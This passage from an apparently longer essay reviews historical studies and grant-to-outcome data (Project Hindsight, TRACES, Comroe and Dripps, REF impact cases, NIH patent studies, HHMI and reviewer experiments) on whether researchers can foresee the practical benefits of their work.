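
### Weapons traced back to research

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense faced questions about why it needed to pay for research when civilian agencies might supply the science. It responded with a large study of its own weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft.

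Teams of scientists and engineers examined each system for science or technology that its predecessor lacked. They asked the engineers who had used a new idea where it came from, then interviewed the people those engineers named, and continued until they reached the originator. They called each step an event, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months, and together they documented 710 events, which they estimated to be a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

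Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw Project Hindsight, and its director, Raymond Isenson, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91 per cent of the events were technology and 9 per cent were science. More than 85 per cent of the technological events occurred after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Nearly all the scientific events also began with a recognised practical problem, and only two events, or 0.3 per cent of the total, came from undirected science.

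Many scientists took this as an attack on basic research, and some politicians welcomed it. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) associates the project with a fashion for commissioned research in the United States and quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1966 that "the time has come to zero in on the targets".

But the investigators had traced technology back only to about 1945, and science to about 1935. Development of one of the missiles, Bullpup, began in 1954, so the search covered at most 19 years of earlier science. The theory behind radar didn't count as an event because physicists had worked it out in the nineteenth century. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far outnumber the recent events. The study's preface states that it "did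 not examine the role of basic science", and that the department remained committed to funding basic research.

The investigators also defined undirected science unusually narrowly. They classified research by where its problem had come from, not by how fundamental the answer was. Research was directed if it started from a stated problem and its results went back to whoever had posed it. A mathematical theory of how to separate signals from noise could therefore count as directed if the mathematician was responding to radar engineers. Undirected research mostly meant small university projects outside any programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission.

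Every event counted equally, whether it was the transistor or a better way of welding aluminium. Isenson defended this by arguing that inventions depend on one another. A transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. This interdependence is a good reason to doubt that anyone can divide up the credit, but it doesn't justify equal shares. Giving more weight to ideas that changed many systems would have increased the credit given to science, since the investigators themselves singled out transistors, information theory and inertial guidance as important to many of the weapons.

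Project Hindsight is better evidence about how to direct research than about whether to direct it. In 85 per cent of cases, researchers were given a fundamental problem and found a new solution themselves, while in fewer than 5 per cent they were helping to make somebody else's solution work. The Navaho missile programme had specific goals but let researchers pursue several approaches at once, and engineers later used the knowledge it produced in many other weapons. A funder could reasonably conclude that it should ask researchers which problem they are working on, but not require a fixed sequence of steps.

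The investigators also examined a sample of important scientific contributions that did not come from the recognised experts of the time. In each case, the researcher's colleagues knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher left the group and found new funding. The investigators concluded that every scientific field needs several funders. With only one, or with several that all deferred to the same experts, these contributions might have been lost, even though the researchers had practical problems in mind.

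### Civilian inventions over a longer period

The NSF, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, commissioned a reply. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, usually known as TRACES. TRACES covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

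The investigators classed about 70 per cent of the important events as "non-mission" research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge, without special regard to its application. About 20 per cent were mission-oriented research, and 10 per cent were development. Non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Scientists had completed about 90 per cent of the non-mission research by ten years before the innovation.

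These dates explain much of the disagreement with Hindsight. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, and only about seven of those happened in the last ten years. If all 30 of the other events happened in those ten years, an investigator who looked back only that far would find seven non-mission events out of 37, or 19 per cent. The share would be higher if some of the other events were older. The choice of period alone could therefore reduce the non-mission share from 70 per cent to as little as 19 per cent.

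Searching further back in time can bias the results toward non-mission research, because large government research programmes were rare before the Second World War and there were fewer missions for older research to serve. There is also no obvious place to stop. Almost every invention can eventually be traced to Newton's work, but that is little help in deciding how much undirected research to fund now.

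The choice of innovations also affected the results. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are research tools, so it is unsurprising that they depended heavily on earlier science. The Hindsight teams mostly compared weapons with older weapons that did the same job, which favoured small engineering improvements.

Counting events in separate categories also hides how they influenced one another. The historian Edwin Layton pointed out in 1971 that TRACES included cases in which practical work had prompted non-mission research that then proved crucial to the innovation. A funder who cut the practical work in such a case might also have lost the curiosity-driven research it prompted.

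### Medical advances and the meaning of "basic"

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, objected to politicians applying the lessons of weapons research to medicine. In 1976 they published a study in *Science* of ten major advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Specialists helped them list 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. They examined about 4,000 scientific articles and selected 529 as essential.

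Comroe and Dripps found that 41 per cent of the essential articles were not clinically oriented, and that 62 per cent reported basic research. They defined basic research broadly, as any research in which the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even in order to treat a disease. The 62 per cent consists of 37 per cent that was not clinically oriented and 25 per cent that was. Someone who studied how a blocked artery damages the heart, hoping to prevent the damage, was doing basic research by this definition but could easily have described a route to impact.

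The 41 per cent is more relevant to the objection. An article counted as clinically oriented if it even briefly mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease, and 217 of the 529 articles did not. But Comroe and Dripps ignored any speculation at the end of an article, where scientists often suggest possible uses. Some of the scientists who wrote these 217 articles could probably have given at least a broad answer to a funder who asked about benefits.

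The share of essential articles with no clinical aim also varied widely between advances. It was about 16 per cent for preventing polio and 17 per cent for surgery on blood vessels, but 56 per cent for diuretic drugs and for new methods of diagnosis. A single figure for all of medicine, or for all of science, would obscure differences that might matter to a funder.

In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians who first nominated advances, how many had declined to answer, or how they counted the later votes. They had also asked other reviewers to select the essential articles for 42 of the topics. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 per topic, while Comroe and Dripps had chosen 6.7. Grant and colleagues note that Comroe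 and Dripps did not report how far the two selections agreed.

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that it could not be repeated, because they found no consistent rule for deciding which knowledge was essential. One of the advances was giving steroids to women about to give birth prematurely, which helps the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about this treatment for years but adopted it widely only after researchers combined the results of many trials in a meta-analysis. The statistical theory of meta-analysis was therefore essential too, and an investigator who included it would also have to consider the mathematics behind it.

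They used citations instead of expert judgement. For each of five advances, they collected scientific papers from 1995 to 1999, listed all the papers these cited, and kept the 5 per cent cited most often. They repeated this twice more, which gave four generations of papers, and then classified each paper by the journal that published it. According to their summary, between 2 and 21 per cent of the papers in the oldest generation were basic, depending on the advance, but their detailed results give 23 per cent for steroids.

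These figures are much lower than 62 per cent, but the method could easily have made them too low. More than a third of the papers were in unclassified journals, and Grant and colleagues kept these papers in the total. Without them, the range for the oldest generation would have been about 3 to 39 per cent. Grant and colleagues also counted as basic only papers in the most basic category of journal, such as *Nature*. The next category, clinical investigation, includes journals such as *Immunology*, and much of the research there would probably have been basic by Comroe and Dripps's definition. Counting both categories as basic, with the unclassified papers still in the total, gives 7 to 45 per cent.

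Looking back further might have raised the share again for some treatments. For steroids it rose from 11 per cent in the newest generation to 23 per cent in the oldest, and for an artificial substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open it rose from 8 to 21 per cent. It did not rise for ultrasound. Grant and colleagues warned against over-interpreting their results. Their keyword search had also collected irrelevant papers, which made up about a fifth of the newest generation for steroids. They argued only that Comroe and Dripps had given funders insufficient evidence for spending more on basic research, not that funders should stop supporting it.

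### Who asked the question

| History | Sponsor or origin | What counted as basic or undirected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | US Department of Defense | Science outside programmes with a practical mission | 0.3% of events |
| TRACES | US National Science Foundation | Research done without special regard to its application | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | Medical researchers replying to Hindsight | Any search for a mechanism | 62% of entries |
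| Grant and colleagues | Mainly the research directorate of the National Health Service in London | Papers in the most basic class of journal | 2–21% of the oldest papers |

Most of these answers suited the people who had asked for them. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. The Hindsight teams found that the department had directly funded 85 per cent of the events, and it used this to argue for continued funding. The NSF learned that the kind of research it supported was vital, and Comroe and Dripps reached the conclusion they needed to rebut Hindsight. The position of Grant and colleagues was less simple. A health service has reasons to prefer research that helps patients soon, but all three worked for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds a great deal of basic biomedical research.

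Hindsight and TRACES could reach different conclusions without anyone falsifying anything. A defence department naturally studies recent weapons and asks which programmes contributed to them, while a science agency is more likely to consider the older discoveries that made an invention possible. Both questions are reasonable, but their answers inform different decisions. Hindsight is more relevant to someone who has to improve a known kind of device within ten years, and TRACES to someone deciding what a country's universities should do over the next thirty.

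### How long research takes to reach use

The Hindsight teams found a median of nine years between directed basic research and its use in the design of a weapon. Some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used. This comparison is weak because the teams identified so few undirected events and their cut-off dates excluded the longest delays. TRACES looked further back and found that non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Both histories indicate that undirected research tends to take longer to become useful, but they differ on how much it contributes.

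Grant and colleagues' figure of about 17 years shows how quickly medical papers cite one another, not how long a discovery takes to reach patients. It is the difference between the median publication dates of their newest and oldest generations of papers, which was 13 years for one treatment, 17 for three others and 21 for the fifth. They chose to stop after four generations and acknowledged that including more would have lengthened the period.

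The history of the steroid treatment gives a more direct measure. Graham Liggins, an obstetrician in New Zealand, was using steroids to start labour in sheep when he noticed that lambs born very early had well-inflated lungs. He published the observation in 1969, and by 1972 he and Ross Howie had published a trial in women that gave good evidence the treatment worked. Doctors did not use it widely until the 1990s, so most of the roughly 30-year delay came after the trial, when the problem was to persuade them to use it. A plan for getting results into use could have helped at that stage, whether or not anyone had asked Liggins for one at the start.

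Grant and colleagues are probably right that nobody could have predicted the treatment's success at the time of the sheep experiments. But an obstetrician studying how labour begins could have named the care of premature babies as a likely area of benefit, so this research would have satisfied a rule that accepted broad answers.

These delays may be a poor guide for an urgent field such as AI safety, because some of the time passed before the relevant problem arose. *Thermus aquaticus* was available for 17 years before Mullis thought of PCR, but Cetus had a heat-stable enzyme within about three years of needing one. If a problem is already pressing and people are looking for anything that might help, an unplanned finding could be useful much sooner than the historical averages. But if nobody is looking, even a finding with an obvious use can be ignored for decades.

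### What tracing backwards leaves out

An investigator who starts from successful inventions can't calculate the return on research, because the full cost of a useful scientific result includes the projects that led nowhere. The Hindsight teams put the median cost of a scientific event funded by the Department of Defense at about $60,000, and of a technological event at about $45,000. These figures leave out unsuccessful projects because the teams studied only work that ended up in a weapon.

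They also missed benefits other than identifiable ideas. More than nine in ten of the contributors whose details they collected had degrees in science or engineering, and the investigators thought education was one of the main ways undirected research had been useful. Scientists doing such research had also built precise instruments that engineers later adopted. A count of events includes neither benefit, so even a perfect count would somewhat undervalue undirected research.

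A list of events also cannot show what would have happened without one of them. Some discoveries save a year or two because several groups are close to making them, while others might not have happened for decades. Both kinds can be equally "essential" to the invention that followed. A discovery's value depends on how much sooner it came than it otherwise would have, and historians can only guess at that, as with Brock and the heat-stable enzyme.

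The investigators studied what researchers had been trying to do, not what they could have told a funder, and this is the most important gap for the argument about routes to impact. They relied on published articles and on interviews with people recalling events from years before. A scientist with no practical aim may still have been able to name a plausible area of benefit, and one with a firm practical aim may have named the wrong benefit. Finding out how often either happens requires comparing what researchers wrote beforehand with what followed, as a later study did using Britain's national assessment of university research, the REF.

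## What records linking grants to outcomes show

Many British research projects leave two accounts of their benefits, one written by the researchers when they applied for a grant and one written years later by their university to claim credit. Universities write the later accounts for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), whose results determine how they share about £2 billion of public money a year, according to *Exploring the application of machine learning to expert evaluation of research impact*. In 2014 the REF included benefits outside academia for the first time, and these counted for 20 per cent of the score. Universities submitted 6,975 impact case studies, each a four-page account of some research and the benefit that followed. Panels of academics and research users scored them on how widely the benefit had spread and how much it mattered.

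### Promised and claimed impact

Yaqub's earlier classification of serendipity relied on anecdotes. To study serendipity more systematically, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023), in *How unpredictable is research impact?*, traced REF cases back to the grants behind them, which gave 2,194 pairs of one case and one grant. They compared the topic of the impact with the funder's remit for every pair. For 209 pairs, they could also compare the impact the researchers had predicted with the impact the university later claimed, and the two were in line in 76 per cent of these pairs.

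The researchers compared the two accounts in each pair by the topic of the impact and by the stakeholders, meaning the people or organisations that would use or benefit from the research. Topics agreed at least to some extent in 84 per cent of pairs and stakeholders in 88 per cent, according to Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?*, a summary for people who help universities put research to use. A topic counted as an exact match only if the same technology or research output appeared in both accounts.

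Matching rates varied between fields. Another summary of the paper, by Research Impact Canada, gives 61 per cent for arts and humanities grants, 39 per cent for grants from the council that funds particle physics and astronomy, 36 per cent for social science and 27 per cent for the life sciences. All four are well below 76 per cent, so they probably refer to a closer kind of match. The order is surprising, because life scientists often have a medical or agricultural use in mind, while astronomers rarely have any. Humanities grants may have a high rate because scholars already know their likely users, such as museums and schools.

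Yaqub and colleagues conclude that impact is broadly predictable, although unpredictability remains important. For several reasons, 76 per cent probably overstates how much researchers can foresee.

### Why the agreement may be overstated

The study includes only projects that led to an impact case, so it can't show how often predictions come true. Suppose 1,000 applicants each predict a benefit, and 30 projects produce the predicted benefit, 10 produce a different one and 960 produce none. Three-quarters of the successful projects would match their applications, but only 3 per cent of all the predictions would have come true. Research Impact Canada takes the study to show that researchers are wrong to call impact unpredictable. The study does show that benefits can resemble the ones in the application, but a funder can't use the 76 per cent figure to judge whether a new applicant's prediction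 is likely to come true.

Universities also chose which successes to submit. According to the review *Research impact*, the 2014 rules required a linear story in which research done between 1993 and 2013 led to impact between 2008 and 2013. Such a story is easier to document if the researchers were aiming at the benefit from the start, because they will know the users and may have kept evidence. If researchers had foreseen only half of all benefits, but universities were about three times as likely to submit a foreseen benefit as an unforeseen one, the study would still find roughly 76 per cent agreement.

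In an earlier draft of the paper, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2022) warned that the REF might be excluding unpredicted and indirect impacts, and that this could get worse as impact counted for more of the score. Impact's weight rose to 25 per cent in 2021, according to *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care* (2026).

Incomplete records may have biased the sample further. *Understanding the funding characteristics of research impact* reports that software linked only 21 per cent of the published 2014 cases to grants. When the investigators read 100 of the unlinked cases, they found a grant for all but seven, so most of the unlinked cases had grants that the software missed. Cases with a more roundabout history may be harder to link and so less likely to appear in studies of this kind.

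The 209 pairs were unusual even among the linked cases. *Data summary*, an unsigned set of working notes on the same 2,194 pairs, lists 1,656 grants, of which only 188 had a statement of potential impact. Most of these 188 were more recent than the others, and few were long projects. Because the 2014 exercise counted impact only up to 2013, they had little time to produce unexpected impact.

The result also depends on how close a match has to be. *Data summary* reports a crude test in which a computer searched the REF cases for the topic labels attached to each grant. It found a complete label in 103 of 1,564 pairs, or 7 per cent, and at least one word from a label in 521, or 33 per cent. *Data summary* considers the method too limited because it missed synonyms and abbreviations, but the two results still illustrate the effect of a looser standard. A reader who accepts a general resemblance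 will find more agreement than one who insists on the same product, and some of it will be coincidence. If Brock had predicted heat-resistant enzymes for washing powder, a generous reader might have counted PCR as a partial match. One could check for coincidence by counting how often a case resembles somebody else's application in the same field.

Some of the agreement may reflect planning rather than foresight. In just over half of the pairs, the researchers had worked with the eventual users (co-production). An archaeologist designing an exhibition with a museum can safely predict that the museum will benefit. In the earlier draft, Yaqub and colleagues reported especially strong agreement in such projects. Funders can reasonably ask for a detailed route to impact from researchers who already have a partner, but the accuracy of those routes is poor evidence that researchers without one could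 supply the same detail.

Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the strong form of premise 1, that nobody can say anything useful in advance about where benefits are likely. If universities had favoured foreseen benefits by three to one, researchers would still have at least roughly foreseen half of the benefits.

### From medical grants to patents

Records of American medical research include the grants that led nowhere. Comroe and Dripps left these out because they worked backwards from successful treatments. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) looked for patents connected to each of 365,380 grants, almost all those the NIH funded between 1980 and 2007.

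Only 8.4 per cent of the grants were directly acknowledged in a patent, usually because the scientists' university had patented their discovery, while 31 per cent had supported a paper that a company later cited in a patent. For 5 per cent of the grants, the citing patent was on a marketed drug. Funders therefore often ask for a route to impact from scientists who will not develop the use themselves. A biologist may know a protein well but know little about which companies are looking for a drug that acts on it.

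These links are imperfect evidence of usefulness. Companies cite papers partly for legal reasons, and a cited paper may have contributed little to the invention. Companies also benefit from research without citing it, for example by hiring scientists who trained on NIH grants.

Li and colleagues found no clear difference between basic and applied grants. People disagree about what counts as basic, so the researchers used several measures: whether a grant concerned a disease, whether it involved human patients or subjects, and whether the NIH had requested research on that problem. For grants that did not concern a disease, they also compared research on simple organisms with research on more complex ones. Companies cited research from 35 per cent of the disease-oriented grants and 30 per cent of the others. The differences on the other measures were even smaller. Grants that did not target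 a disease seemed to take longer to contribute to marketed drugs, but they eventually contributed about as often.

This is some of the best available evidence on premise 3, that the exploratory projects lost are worth more than the directed projects that replace them. If the two kinds of grant lead to patents about equally often, neither side can claim a large advantage on average. But a few patents are worth far more than the rest, so similar counts could hide a large difference in value. The records also cover only funded projects, whereas premise 3 is about the projects that a rule keeps out.

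The result also may not hold for all basic research, because each NIH institute funds research that may be relevant to its own mission, usually a group of diseases or a part of the body. Most NIH basic research therefore resembles what the OECD calls oriented basic research, and a scientist who receives a grant can already name a broad area of benefit. The finding that such research does about as well as applied research supports accepting broad answers about impact, but it doesn't show how well research does when nobody can give even a broad one.

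### Longer chains from papers to patents

Research can also contribute to a patent that never cites it. For example, a company's patent might cite a recent paper on a protein, and that paper might depend on an older one about how to measure proteins. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced such chains of citations through 32 million research articles and 4.8 million American patents. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from it, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away.

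Among papers cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents connected to an earlier paper. The shortest chain was typically two to four steps long. Papers in mathematics tended to be further from patents than papers in fields such as computer science.

The 80 per cent is not the share of research that proves useful, because scientists often cite a paper only in passing, and a chain of passing mentions will eventually connect almost anything. The lengths of the chains are more informative. At a distance of three steps, at least two further papers have to appear before the patent, and other people may write them. A researcher with an even chance of guessing each of the three steps would have a one in eight chance of guessing them all, but might still be right about the patent's general area.

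### Benefits outside the area funded

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured how many patents NIH money causes and where they arise. The NIH may give more money to areas that are already promising, so comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would be misleading. They avoided this problem by using the way the NIH selects grants.

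Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so which ones get funded is largely luck. Azoulay and colleagues divided research into areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year. Suppose eight applications from one area are close to the cut-off. Four would normally succeed, but if six do, the area gets a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues compared the patents that followed in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

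An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by companies, or one for every two or three grants. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about zero to a little over five patents. A simpler method that did not rely on chance differences in funding gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to the objection that the NIH favours promising areas, which might have produced more patents anyway.

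Azoulay and colleagues separated the patents by disease area and found that $10 million produced about 1.4 additional patents in the funding institute's own area and 2.2 in other areas. These figures were calculated separately and add up to more than the overall 2.7, so the split is approximate. By these figures, 61 per cent of the patents were in other disease areas, compared with 46 per cent by the simpler method. An institute that counted only patents in its own area would therefore miss about half of the total.

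Researchers may well have foreseen many of the patents in other disease areas. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the National Cancer Institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos. The biologist doing the study would probably know that it could also be relevant to ageing and tissue regrowth. Conversely, a cancer grant could lead to a cancer drug that works in a way nobody had imagined. The split between disease areas therefore shows how much a funder with a narrow list of acceptable benefits would leave out, but not how much scientists foresaw.

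In the same data, the estimated effect of funding hardly changed when Azoulay and colleagues allowed for differences between diseases and scientific approaches. One explanation they suggest is that the NIH can't tell in advance which areas have the most potential for new inventions. Among grants close to the funding cut-off, those that ranked higher did not lead to noticeably more papers or patents than those that ranked lower. However, they cite earlier research on all funded grants, which found that better scores did go with better results. Reviewers may be able to tell a strong application from a mediocre one but unable to rank two of similar quality.

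### Expected and unexpected subjects

The NIH also sorts its grants into nearly 300 overlapping categories, such as tobacco and nanotechnology. For *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues trained software to assign the same categories to papers. They then compared 1.25 million pairs, each made up of one of about 91,000 grants and a paper that resulted from it.

In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant lacked. This includes the 13 per cent in which the paper had none of the grant's categories, so 57 per cent of papers combined expected and unexpected subjects. The other 30 per cent contained nothing unexpected. Aslan and colleagues also grouped similar categories together, so that a move between two headings about tobacco would not count as unexpected. This lowered the share of papers with something unexpected from 70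 to 58 per cent. Allowing for software errors instead lowered it from 70 to 66 per cent.

Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a new category may not have surprised the researchers, who might have expected the result without mentioning it in the application. Papers from grants with many categories were also less likely to contain a new one, since fewer possibilities remained. If a funder checked routes to impact in a similar way, applicants could make their predictions look better by listing more possible benefits.

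Papers from disease-oriented grants were slightly less likely to cover unexpected subjects, which fits the usual view that basic research produces more surprises. But grants awarded in response to an NIH request for research on a particular problem were about four percentage points more likely than others to lead to a paper on an unexpected subject, after allowing for differences such as grant size. Evidently, a funder can choose the problem without preventing researchers from finding something else.

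### Foreseeable areas and unforeseeable uses

The British study suggests that most impact is predictable, while the American studies found widespread unexpected results. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the investigators counted.

| Study | Comparison | As expected | Elsewhere or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaqub and colleagues | Impact predicted in an application and claimed in a REF case | 76% of pairs in line | 24% not in line |
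| Azoulay and colleagues | Disease area of the funder and of the patents that followed | 1.4 extra patents per $10 million | 2.2 extra patents per $10 million |
| Aslan and colleagues | Categories of a grant and of its papers | 87% of papers shared at least one | 70% of papers had at least one new one |

Yaqub and colleagues asked whether the eventual benefit resembled the predicted one, and a project could meet that test even if it also produced benefits that nobody had predicted. Azoulay and colleagues counted every patent, so a project that led to one patent in its own area and one elsewhere added to both totals. Aslan and colleagues found that such a mixture is normal, at least for papers.

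Researchers can probably foresee the broad area of a benefit often, its users sometimes, and the particular use much less often. The evidence is weaker for the claim about particular uses, which is inferred from the lengths of the citation chains, the number of patents that other people develop, and cases such as PCR. Nobody has shown for a large sample of projects how often researchers could have named the eventual product, and the 2017 and 2019 studies of NIH grants did not compare patents with what applicants had written.

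A narrow list of benefits distorts the choice between projects less than the missing patents might suggest. In the earlier example, a reviewer rejected the better project, which was exploratory, after counting only a tenth of its payoff but all of the routed project's. If the reviewer had counted half of each, the exploratory project would have won, with a score of 1 against 0.75. Missing benefits change the order only if they are a much larger share of what exploratory projects produce than of what routed projects produce. Among NIH grants, basic and applied research differed only slightly in how often papers moved into new subjects. The difference could be larger for a funder whose applicants include pure mathematicians.

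### How specific a route can reasonably be

A funder can reasonably ask most applicants which area their research might benefit and who might use the results. It can also ask what the next researcher could do with a successful result, since the applicant is likely to know that person's work. It should not expect applicants to describe the later steps in detail, because those will usually depend on papers that other people have not yet written. Applicants who are working with a hospital or a manufacturer, or whose research is already close to use, can be more specific.

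A grant should also not depend on the research producing the particular benefit the applicant named. More than half of NIH-funded papers combined a subject from the original grant with a new one, so a funder that penalised researchers for adding new subjects would discourage something productive researchers commonly do. For the same reason, applicants should be able to name benefits outside the funder's remit, even if the funder gives them less weight.

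A serious weakness of broad answers, however, is that almost anyone can give one. Researchers behind successful British projects usually named roughly the right topic and users, but those behind unsuccessful projects may have given equally sensible answers. The REF data don't include the unsuccessful projects, so they can't show whether the answers differed. Until somebody compares the two groups, a funder has good grounds for using a broad route to check that a project belongs in its programme, but little evidence for preferring the applicant whose route is more detailed or more confident.

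## Comparisons of funding rules and experiments on reviewers

Researchers can often name the broad area where their work might be useful, but asking them to do so may still change what they propose. According to premise 2, when funders require a named route to impact, researchers propose less exploratory work or funders pay for less of it. A direct test would give similar scientists different rules and compare what they propose and which projects win funding, but no published study appears to have done this for routes to impact. The closest evidence comes from comparing funders whose rules differ in many ways at once, and from studies of how reviewers treat unusual ideas.

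### Long appointments and project grants

The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose in advance. Its grants last three to five years, after which scientists have to compete for renewal. HHMI, a private charity, funds people rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, usually renewed the first appointment, and gave those it dropped about two years of funding to wind down. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) to test Manso's prediction that researchers explore more when their funder tolerates early failure.

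HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably have done well anyway. The three economists therefore compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave most weight to the prize-winners whose earlier records were most like those of HHMI's appointees, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

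Appointment to HHMI raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39 per cent, and output of papers in the top 1 per cent for citations by 96 per cent. HHMI's scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. The keywords on their papers differed more from those on their earlier work, which suggests they had taken up new topics.

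The increase in failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems. If a group publishes 39 per cent more papers and 35 per cent more failures, its failure rate hardly changes. The share of top papers rises by about 41 per cent. Exploration alone should have raised the failure rate, so something else, such as more money, probably helped too.

HHMI's scientists had more money, time, freedom and prestige than NIH-funded scientists, and HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show in publication records. The comparison can't separate these influences. It also hardly tests the effect of requiring a route to impact, because NIH applicants mainly have to supply a detailed research plan. A biologist can write such a plan for a study of cell division in frogs without naming a treatment. The results are a good reason to consider longer grants and more freedom to change plans,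 and a funder could offer both while still asking every applicant about likely benefits.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The experimenters recruited 142 accomplished researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals with the applicants' names removed. Reviewers worked alone and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact "on disease care, patients, or research".

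A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject headings. Boudreau and colleagues then searched the medical literature for every pair of headings in a proposal, and counted the proposal as more novel if more of its pairs had never appeared together. On their main estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 3.9). The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

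However, the experimenters could randomize only who read each proposal, because nobody can make a proposal more novel and leave everything else about it the same. In the raw data, novelty and scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The penalty appeared only when Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for subject, the author's publication record and features such as the number of figures. They had the necessary information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They argue that these adjustments left little room for hidden differences in quality, but they couldn't rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects on average.

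The random assignment gives firmer evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers. Ranking proposals by their closest experts' scores, instead of the average of all their reviewers' scores, would have moved a typical proposal about 32 places out of 150. A funder that brings in outsiders to judge impact could therefore change which projects win just by changing who reviews them.

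Every reviewer answered the same question, so the experiment can't show whether asking about impact caused the penalty. Reviewers could count benefits to later research, which many impact rules leave out. A narrower question might have produced a larger penalty, or reviewers might have marked down the same proposals whatever they were asked.

Other studies suggest that reviewers dislike only some kinds of novelty. *Evaluating Novelty*, a 2017 study of panels that choose research and development projects, found that projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they had requested. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) examined about 20,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 scientific journals and found that editors were, if anything, more likely to accept those that combined earlier work in unusual ways. Unlike grant reviewers, though, journal reviewers can see the results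 of the research they judge.

### Slow recognition of novel papers

If reviewers mark down novel proposals, the loss depends on what those proposals would have produced. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied how other scientists later used novel research. They examined the journals cited in about 660,000 papers from 2001. A paper counted as novel if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and it scored higher if the journals came from distant areas of science. Only 11 per cent of papers qualified. They called papers that scored in the top 1 per cent of their field highly novel, and the other papers with new combinations moderately novel.

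The table compares both groups with papers that made no new combination, after adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors. Its figures use citations over 15 years unless noted otherwise.

| Outcome | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being among the 1% most cited | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| Odds of being among the 10% least cited, rather than in the middle 80% | No clear difference | 15% higher |
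| Odds of being among the 1% most cited within the home field | 11% lower | No clear difference |
| Odds of being among the 1% most cited by other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| Years of citations needed before a clear overall advantage appears | 9 | 4 |
| Impact factor of the journal | About 10% lower | About 17% lower |

Some committees use a journal's impact factor, the average number of recent citations to its papers, as a quick measure of quality. A committee that relied on it, or that counted citations two years after publication, would have marked down many papers that later did unusually well. A committee drawn only from the papers' own fields might also have missed much of their value, because their advantage came from other fields.

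The advantage is large in relative terms, but success remains rare. If a conventional paper has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the top group, a comparable highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6 per cent. Even this estimate may be too favourable, because Wang and colleagues excluded new combinations that no other paper reused within three years and had no data on novel projects that failed before producing a paper. Citations also measure use by other scientists, so a highly cited paper may have no practical benefit.

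Novel research can also have an obvious practical purpose. One of the highly novel papers was by Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator, and colleagues. They found that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off. Nobody had known how the drug worked, and the discovery suggested new ways to treat bipolar disorder and possibly cancer. Klein could easily have named bipolar disorder as an area of benefit, so a rule requiring a broad route to impact would not have excluded the project. Reviewers might still have rejected it because the combination of ideas was unfamiliar.

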